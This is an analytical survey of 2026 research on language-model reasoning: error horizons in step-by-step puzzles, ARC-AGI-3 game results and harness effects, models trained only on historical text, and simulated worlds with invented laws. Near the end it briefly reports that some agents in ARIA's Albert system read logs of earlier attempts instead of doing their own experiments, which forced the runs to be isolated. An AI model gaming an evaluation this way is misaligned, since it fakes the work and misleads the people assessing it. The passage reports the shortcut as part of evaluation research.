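*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026, ICML) gives a much more pessimistic estimate. In its main task, the model must rearrange a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. The depth of a puzzle is the fewest swaps that solve it. The model writes down each swap and the resulting row, and its answer counts as correct if the swaps lead to the target order.

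Twelve models fell to 50% accuracy at depths ranging from 19 (Qwen-2.5-7B) to 31 (o3-mini). GPT-4o reached that level at depth 22, Claude Opus 4.5 at 27 and o3 at 29.

Guo and colleagues replace LeCun's constant error rate with one that rises along the chain of steps. For GPT-4o, they estimate it at 0.02 + 0.001d at step d. The chance of completing d steps without an error is then at most about

exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

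which reaches 50% at about 22 steps. With a constant rate of 0.02, it would take about 35. The formula gives 35% at depth 30, where GPT-4o actually scored 34%, but the researchers had fitted the formula to these same results.

The researchers attribute the rising error rate to attention, which spreads over more tokens as the text grows and makes the current state harder to retrieve. They consider this a limit of the architecture, because changes in instructions and training barely helped. Encouraging longer reasoning added about one percentage point on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, and revealing the minimum number of swaps added about six. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions raised its accuracy by 6.2 points on the easiest puzzles but by only 0.9 points on those deeper than 20. Reducing the context window of Llama-3.3-70B from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 hardly changed its horizon,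 so running out of context was not the cause.

A tool made a much larger difference. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, models scored 17% to 42% alone and 76% to 94% with a solver. But the solver found the complete solution, so the models only had to call it and copy the result. The comparison shows how unreliable the models were without help, but not whether they could have written the solver.

### Is the limit architectural?

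The two studies measured different things, and their headline figures are not directly comparable.

| | Running sum | Neighbour swaps |
|---|---|---|
| State to keep track of | One total | The order of 8 to 16 items |
| What the question supplies | Every step | Start, target and allowed swaps |
| Success rate at the reported length | 80% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | More than 100 steps | 29 steps |
| Longest result | GPT-5, 2,176 steps | o3-mini, 31 steps |

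DeepSeek-R1, which appears in both studies, completed more than 100 additions at the stricter success rate but only 29 swaps at the looser one. In Apple's experiment it solved 18% of the eight-disc towers, each of which takes at least 255 moves. All three tasks require tracking a state exactly, so the architecture cannot limit all of them to about 30 steps.

The amount of information in the state might explain the difference. Recording the order of 16 items takes about 44 bits, while recording the position of eight discs on three pegs takes about 13. But Guo and colleagues found similar horizons when models simulated simple machines with at most 16 states, which can be recorded in four bits. Familiarity may matter too, since the solution to the tower is widely available.

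The settings may also have lowered the results. Guo and colleagues ran o3 and o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, and they describe the reasoning models' horizons as lower bounds. They capped the visible answer at 8,192 tokens, excluding the hidden reasoning of models such as o3. The cap was probably not the main cause of failure, because it or a timeout cut off only 12 of the 2,880 failed answers they examined.

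The smaller o3-mini reasoned without error for longer than both o3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Guo and colleagues suggest that its reasoning strategies extend the horizon beyond what would be expected from its architecture alone. If so, training can change that horizon. Their fine-tuning experiment is weak evidence against this, because it used one 8-billion-parameter model, few examples, and imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

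The theory does not establish an architectural limit either. With the dimensions the researchers assumed for GPT-4o, their upper bound allows a single attention layer to distinguish about 2¹⁸⁴²⁵ states, while a row of 16 items has only about 2⁴⁴ possible orders. They agree that total capacity is not what limits the models. The measured spread of attention accounts for only about 11% of the rise in the error rate that their formula needs. They attribute the rest to weakening attention to the relevant tokens, but did not measure this separately. The theorems about a fixed number of layers do not fill this gap, because writing out intermediate steps removes that restriction.

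Horizons grew with model size, from 19 or 20 steps in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to 28 in models with 70 to 72 billion. Guo and colleagues relate this to the square root of the models' width (how many numbers represent each token), but they compared only four models, and the total number of parameters fits the results equally well. It is also puzzling that Llama-3.3-70B reached its 50% point at 28 swaps and GPT-4o at 22, yet Llama was less accurate on puzzles deeper than 20, with 25% correct compared with 28% for GPT-4o. This is possible only if Llama's accuracy fell very steeply after 28 swaps.

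Long procedures were still a problem for leading models in early 2026. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two of them on deep logic circuits, in which each layer of operations depends on the one before. They answered 1% of the deepest problems correctly without tools and 88% with a tool for running code. Unlike the solver in Guo and colleagues' experiment, this tool did not come with a ready-made solution. Most of the test problems were very deep, so the results do not show where accuracy began to fall.

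These measurements predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models of late 2026, so they do not show how far those models can go without tools. If the limit comes from the architecture, newer transformers of similar width should reach 50% on the swapping puzzles at about the same depth, regardless of their training.

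## Unfamiliar games without instructions

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tasks test whether a model can work out an unfamiliar rule, whereas running sums and the Tower of Hanoi test whether it can keep applying a rule it knows. The ARC-AGI rules are usually easy to apply once found, but they differ from task to task, so practice on earlier tasks should help as little as possible.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

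In 2019 Chollet proposed that tests of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A program that plays Go very well after millions of practice games is more skilled than a person who plays passably after one afternoon, but the person has learned far more from each game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, runs the tests. It uses the same idea to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that could learn every skill people can, at least as efficiently as they do.

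ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The first version, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 × 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must infer the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. In an invented example, every input contains several blue outlines on a black background. In the outputs, the closed outlines have yellow interiors, and the outlines with a gap are unchanged. The solver must then draw the output for a grid with outlines of other shapes and sizes.

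Solving the example requires a sense of inside and outside but no words or schooling. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls such basic ideas core knowledge, a term from developmental psychology. All three versions of the test are limited to these ideas.

### How models overtook the first two versions

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By early 2024, developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best score had risen to only about 34%.

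Scores rose once systems began to adapt to each puzzle. In the 2024 competition, systems reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a model on a puzzle's examples before it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 set a record by writing long chains of thought.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but rules that take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds for one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. At launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported that conventional language models scored 0% and reasoning models less than 10%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%. Commercial models improved faster, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8% in November.

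The Foundation doubts that these scores reflect only adaptation to new puzzles. The private puzzles are not copies of the public ones, but they are similar in style. A developer can have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. The Foundation believes that something like this happened with both versions, deliberately or not. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received the puzzles as grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colours that ARC assigns to those digits. This shows that the training data contained ARC puzzles, but not how much they contributed to the score.

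### Games with no stated rules

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark on 25 March 2026. It replaces the puzzles of earlier versions with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Nothing in the game changes between actions, so quick reflexes don't help.

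Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared games in pairs. Two games were probably too similar if one program could play both and still be less than half as long as two separate programs.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private. ARC Prize uses these to test commercial models over the internet, with a small risk that the contents leak. The last 55 are fully private and are used for the competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public games should help only a little.

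Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. This criterion is the basis for the Foundation's statement that humans score 100%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), however, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimate from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%.

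The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Let h be the human baseline for a level, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a the number the AI took. The AI's score for that level is then

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. Needing twice as many actions as the baseline gives 25%, and needing ten times as many would give 1%. Reasoning and tool calls do not count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, so the first level of a six-level game contributes 1/21 of the game's score and the last contributes 6/21. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the overall result is the average across games.

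A result of 60% can therefore come from completing 60% of the weighted levels as efficiently as people do, or from completing all of them with about 29% more actions than people need.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different scores, also all below 1%, under the original rules, which used the second-best of ten players as the baseline. A model that completed only the first level of every six-level game, at the baseline number of actions, would have scored 4.8%. The leading models therefore failed most of the first levels or took far more actions than the baseline to complete them.

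### What went wrong in 160 replays

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines how two slightly later models failed, GPT-5.5 (which scored 0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%). The Foundation's staff wrote down a winning strategy for each public game and had AI coding agents compare these strategies with the models' reasoning in 160 replays. People then checked the findings.

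Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player must turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. By step 4 Opus had identified the key that turned the container, and by step 6 it had observed another key apply the paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 played ls20, a game about key combinations, as if it were Breakout, and wasted its actions testing Breakout's rules. Models made a similar mistake in the base-9 arithmetic experiments, where a familiar pattern interfered with an unfamiliar rule.

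Winning a level could reinforce a misunderstanding. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

Opus tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, sometimes including the right one, but did not commit to any. In the game ar25, where movements are mirrored, it named the mirror effect and then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. However, GPT-5.5's explanations came from a special mode designed to draw them out, so it may have reasoned differently in the scored runs.

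### Memory between moves

In July 2026 OpenAI blamed much of the confusion on the official testing software, which deleted the model's hidden reasoning after each action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the oldest moves disappeared as well.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings changed, so that the software kept the model's reasoning and summarised old text instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it does not use provider-specific settings for its official scores, to keep comparisons fair.

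A harness is the software around a model that supplies its inputs, memory and tools. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and described the tests in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The table shows Astra's scores on the semi-private games.

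| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. The most surprising result is the gain of more than 60 points in the last row, where reasoning was set to "none". If that means the model did no hidden reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, and the gain must have come from keeping the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately.

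In the adapter run at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline excludes everyone who got stuck, which makes it harder to beat. But the testers may have used more actions than they needed, because they earned a bonus for each game they solved however many moves they made, and trying a key can be quicker for a person than thinking about what it does.

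Astra's run at 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

ARC Prize had expected even an AI that solved the games to need many more actions than a person. Instead, leading models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, generally played about as efficiently as people. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) found a similar pattern with another system, which cleared 143 of the 183 public levels and typically needed 77% as many actions as the human baseline on those it cleared.

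### Rules in shorthand

Astra's notes suggest how it avoided the earlier models' mistakes. In a game called s5i5, the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms by clicking on controls. Astra invented a shorthand in which "9−=(39,4)" recorded the cell to click for one of the operations, and "Lengths: 14=1" meant that the mechanism with colour number 14 currently had length 1. It could then write a plan in one line: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1".

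In another game, wa30, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way the player is facing. Astra could plan its next move from such a line without retracing its earlier moves. Tong and colleagues' route-planning models had no such record.

Other models had written similar notes. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July, translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than those of earlier models.

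When ARC Prize also let Astra write and run code, it built small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and later for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

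### Does the score belong to the model?

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The widely quoted scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol differ in both model and harness, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Both had a large effect. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37.

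The Foundation originally objected to harnesses that contain human strategies for the games. Researchers at Duke University had built one around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Chollet argued at the launch that if ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools, a system with general intelligence should not need hand-crafted help either.

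That objection does not apply well to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about the games and provides features that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT. People remember their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter makes the comparison with them fairer in this respect. The Standard harness also measures whether a model can decide what to write down when it will forget the rest. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should pass under those conditions too, and it now publishes both scores. The adapter result better indicates what Astra can learn in an unfamiliar game, while the standard result is better for comparing models.

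Harnesses designed for the games raised older models' scores even further. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% on the public games. It instructs the model to write a program that reduces the grid to the few facts that matter and predicts how each action will change them. After every move, the model compares the prediction with the result and corrects the program if they differ. Once the program appears reliable, the model uses it to search for a winning sequence of actions. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a similar method with Claude Opus 4.8, and with Claude Fable 5 on games where Opus scored below 80.

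These results are weaker evidence about novelty, because the public games are easier and anyone can study them while designing a harness. The Foundation itself released a harness that scores 100% by replaying human moves. The results still suggest that the models of early summer could already work out many of the rules if made to keep records and check their predictions. The newest models need less of this help. In *Tycho* (2026), four models from late 2026 averaged at least 98.68% on the public games whether or not the harness made them build a program. For GPT-6.2, building the program mainly saved actions.

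### Could practice on similar games explain it?

At the launch, the Foundation warned about systems trained on large numbers of synthetic games in the style of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra does not address whether OpenAI trained it this way. Astra is unlikely to have seen the private games, although the semi-private ones pass through a company's servers whenever ARC Prize tests that company's models. The designers know how the private games differ from the public ones, but the difference between the private games and Astra's training data is still what Hupkes and colleagues call an assumed shift.

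Astra's dependence on memory is indirect evidence against the simplest form of contamination, which is memorising the games. A model that had memorised them would have little need to remember what it discovered while playing, yet Astra scored 36 points lower at maximum effort when it had only its own notes. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out. It could teach useful habits, such as trying every key once and writing down the result, which would help most when the model can remember what it found.

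Systems built for the competition show how far a much weaker model can get with good methods. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used a downloadable language model, compressed to run on one graphics card without internet access. The agents tested guesses about each game with short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games, although one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to parameters from reinforcement learning. The human designer supplied the methods, so the result does not show that a model would develop them without practice or instructions.

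The score also doesn't fully match Chollet's definition, because it counts actions only from the first move of each game and ignores everything a system learned beforehand. Astra had already learned from far more text than any person could read, though people also bring years of experience to the games. Astra's score shows that it needs little experience of a new game given what it already knows, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person over its whole history.

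### What closed games leave untested

Every game in ARC-AGI-3 has a fixed goal, and the same actions always have the same effects, so a single failed prediction shows that a model has the rules wrong. In a game involving chance, a failed prediction could be bad luck, and the model would need many observations to tell. *OPINE-World* (2026), which describes another system that writes a game's rules as a program, says the system would need "significant extensions" for random or continuous settings. It adds that even a program that reproduces every move so far may be wrong about objects the player has not yet touched.

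The games also test the ability to carry out long procedures much less than they test learning. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions, fewer than a six-disc Tower of Hanoi requires. A high score shows that a model can find a new rule and combine it with others, but gives little evidence of whether it could apply that rule thousands of times without a mistake.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he finds it vindicating that Astra builds such models, but says the key unanswered question is how robust they are. He expects Astra to perform best where answers are easy to check and to fail often on open-ended tasks in the real world.

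ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim that it is AGI. The Foundation had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, and it acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Chollet and others reviewed this assessment before it appeared.

Other companies' models soon came close to Astra's best score. The next table combines the highest scores in ARC Prize's list with Standard harness results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

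| Model | Release in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The winning entry in the competition, where systems must run offline, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, which the Foundation is retiring from the competition. The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a solver to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

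## Discoveries that the training data could not contain

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game are new to the player, but they combine simple ideas that people and models already have. By contrast, some scientific discoveries needed an idea that nobody had written down. It is hard to test whether a language model could produce such an idea, because a model trained on today's web has read about all the famous examples. Some researchers therefore train models only on text from before a discovery. Others put current models in simulated worlds with made-up laws.

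### The Einstein test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI system has reached general intelligence by training it only on knowledge from before a discovery and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes a "1911 cutoff" test, in which the model has to discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. A Chinese news article, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), describes a version with a 1901 cutoff, in which the model has to derive the results that Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

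Five researchers from universities in Canada, Israel, Denmark and the United States published a more detailed protocol in May 2026. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects the knowledge that existed before it. The testers then describe the problems scientists faced at the time. The model can ask for experiments, and a team of experts supplies the data if the experiment was possible in that period. To pass, the model must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

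The description of the problem can easily give away the answer. One of the protocol's examples is to ask the model to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But Einstein deduced time dilation from special relativity, and nobody had observed it before 1905.

An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) suggests that telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 would not be enough. A 20-billion-parameter model had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. One of the five pairs consisted of Einstein's account of fast-moving bodies and an earlier one by Hendrik Lorentz, which relied on the aether, a supposed medium for light. The model was right in 87% of trials when the text named the theories, but in only 48%, about chance, when the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary labels. With the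 labels, it was still right every time about relativity, whose formulas contain the distinctive factor 1/√(1 − v²), but only about 35% of the time on the other four pairs.

### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, which was, to their knowledge, the largest language model trained only on historical text. It has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because American copyright had expired on works from 1930 and earlier. Olmo 3 trained on up to 23 times as many tokens.

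The model cannot take the Einstein test, because its training text includes 15 years of writing about general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but do not report attempting them. Their main experiment tests whether a model that has never read about digital computers can learn to program one.

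To isolate the effect of the training text, they also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse across standard tests overall. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Language style may explain some of the remaining gap. In *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), rewriting benchmark questions in a different language style lowered the score of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, from 66% to 54%.

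The programming test used HumanEval, a set of short exercises in Python, which dates from 1991. Levine and colleagues gave historical and modern models of several sizes a few Python functions as examples, then counted the exercises that each model solved at least once in 100 attempts. The historical models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with scale. Each of their correct programs was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to a program in the prompt.

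The best example involves a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a text by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If n is a letter's position, counting from 0 for a to 25 for z, the encoding function computes

(n + 5) mod 26

where "mod 26" means the remainder after division by 26. The letter y has position 24, so it becomes 29 mod 26 = 3, which is d. The historical model copied the function and changed the plus sign to a minus:

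(n − 5) mod 26

This turns 3 into −2 mod 26 = 24, so d becomes y again.

Levine and colleagues say that this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The evidence is thin, because the model had 100 attempts and the right answer differs from the prompt by a single character, so a lucky copying mistake would also have counted. Ciphers of this kind are also much older than 1930, so the idea of undoing a shift was not new to the model, although the notation was.

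### Leaks, bad scans and small libraries

A model trained on old text is free of contamination only if all the text really is old. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, and later editions of old books add introductions and footnotes. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that a journal's catalogue date may be the year the series began, so a volume published decades later passes the date filter.

Levine and colleagues filtered their collection with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could give information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

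Such leaks may have affected another of their experiments, which measured the probability the model assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The model gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, but the drop was largest for the 1950s and 1960s. Leaked text about the 1930s and 1940s could have made those decades look easier to predict than they were. In an Einstein test, a few leaked pages on general relativity could supply the answer, so anyone claiming a success would need to search the training text carefully.

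Modern influence can also enter when developers turn the model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues took their first training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Later they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade the model's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to talk with it. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website.

Text quality is another difficulty, because nearly all of the text comes from scanned paper. With the same computation, models trained on the output of conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based scanning systems make fewer errors, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

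Michael Hla attempted the Einstein test itself with Machina Mirabilis, another model trained on historical text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (July 2026) mentions this attempt but still treats the rediscovery of general relativity as an open challenge.

No larger historical model seems to have followed talkie. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one in the summer of 2026 at the level of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, but in September their website still listed it as planned. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), an October paper on a Polish historical model, lists two other large projects. Ranke-4B is a family of models with 4 billion parameters and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Both are smaller than talkie, although a cutoff of 1913 suits the Einstein test better.

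Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But Wilkowski (2026) argues in *Jak zbudować historyczny model językowy odporny na anachronizmy?* that too little of this text is ready for training. Even a trillion tokens would be only about a sixth of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If today's historical models fail, that is therefore weak evidence about language models in general, since a model of the same size trained on modern text would probably be too weak for the task as well.

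### Can a language model make the jump?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind (2026) argues that the main obstacle is a missing kind of reasoning rather than size. He divides reasoning into three kinds, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case: rain wets the pavement and it has rained, so the pavement is wet. Induction infers the rule from many rainy days and wet pavements. Abduction starts from a surprising observation, such as a wet pavement, and proposes an explanation, such as rain in the night. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that scientific invention requires.

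General relativity is his example because Einstein had little data. Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Its one known failure was a small drift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce. Deduction could not have supplied the new theory's basic assumptions either, because it only draws consequences from assumptions one already has.

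According to Zahavy, Einstein found the central assumption of general relativity by imagining a physical experience. A physicist stands in a closed box that a constant force accelerates through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor accelerates towards them, so they all appear to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable, which is now called the equivalence principle. Zahavy infers that an AI system needs to be able to run such simulations, and recommends world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. He accepts that a language model might derive the rest of the theory if given Einstein's assumptions.

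The paper contains no experiment, and its argument has several weak points. Scientists may have reasons other than a wrong prediction to look for a new theory. Zahavy himself writes that Einstein was motivated by a conflict between theories, since Newton's gravity acted at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. He also thinks an AI system could plausibly find such contradictions in the scientific literature.

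It is also unclear that the equivalence principle requires physical experience. In Newton's theory, an object falls with acceleration

a = (m_g / m_i) · g

where m_g is the mass on which gravity acts, m_i is the object's resistance to being accelerated, and g is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to about one part in a billion, so everything falls at the rate g. In the accelerating box everything also appears to fall at one rate. A system that knew only the formulas could notice the match. The bold step was to assume that no experiment at all, including one with light, could distinguish the two situations. Zahavy does not show that a person needs bodily sensations to make that assumption, or that a model could not make it by reasoning in text.

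*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses a similar leap in a case where the data did conflict with the theory. Classical physics implied that a hot body should radiate infinite energy at high frequencies. Max Planck avoided this by assuming that energy is exchanged only in amounts

E = hν

where ν is the frequency and h a constant. Classical mechanics offered no reason for the assumption. Planck's case suggests that large prediction errors can reveal that a theory is wrong without showing what should replace it. If so, the scarcity of data is not what makes such leaps hard.

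Zahavy also cites the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of abduction, because they provide too few examples for statistics and no instructions to reason from. Models now solve nearly all of them, which leaves his narrower claim that models cannot invent new physical principles by experimenting in their imagination. The drop to chance accuracy in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* fits this claim, but that experiment tested one fairly small model on recognising reinterpretations rather than inventing them.

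The Einstein test would need training text that ends before 1907, rather than in 1911, to test whether a model can make the jump to the equivalence principle. Einstein published the principle in a German review article in 1907, so a training set of German journals up to 1911 could include it. A model trained on that set would mostly have to do the derivation, which Zahavy thinks a model might manage.

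### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can use simulated worlds, but not historical text, to test the newest models. If a world's designers invent its laws and keep them secret, no model can have read about them. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* recommends using such worlds alongside historical tests. If AI systems succeeded at both but still made no comparable advance in real physics, one explanation would be that few simple, testable theories are left to find.

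The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, built a system called Albert for this purpose. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each world has about five hidden rules that differ completely from those on Earth, and three to six instruments for acting on the world or measuring it.

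Albert divides the work among several agents that all use the same language model. One makes the first observations. Another reads the records and proposes hypotheses with experiments to test them, a third picks the most useful experiment, and a fourth carries it out. When the records approach the limit of the context window, another agent condenses them. The cycle continues until the agent in charge submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

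In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 found all but one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and those worlds have some rules that no model found. Scores had risen considerably in the six months before June 2026.

The scoring is generous in some respects. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted only the best run. It gave no credit for partly correct rules, but it did not penalise false ones. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, the technical account by Albert's developers, acknowledge that a model that finds three rules and invents two others could score as well as one that finds the same three and invents none. Other language models graded the theories, and people checked a sample. ARIA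 keeps the rules secret to keep them out of training data, so outsiders cannot judge how strange the rules are.

In early runs, some agents looked through the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so ARIA had to isolate the runs from one another. In a separate task, Albert mixed 40 compounds to make the best possible material. Letting it write programs or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little.

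A model's failure in an artificial world can also be the designer's fault. Melchior, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2026) built DiscoverPhysics, which has 22 worlds with altered laws of motion, some of which contain invisible particles. The strongest of eleven leading models passed only about half of the worlds. However, Lorup (2026) points out in *Openhagen Worlds* that other researchers found the permitted experiments could not always distinguish the right answer from a wrong one.

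Lorup tried to rule out this problem in Openhagen Worlds, which appeared in November 2026. It has 27 types of task at 178 levels of difficulty, and a program generates a new hidden system for each attempt. Each experiment the model runs uses part of a fixed budget, and a program checks its answer. In one of the easiest tasks, one of 32 samples is contaminated, and the model can test any group of samples together but has only five tests. Since 2⁵ = 32, it must choose groups so that every test halves the number of samples that could be contaminated.

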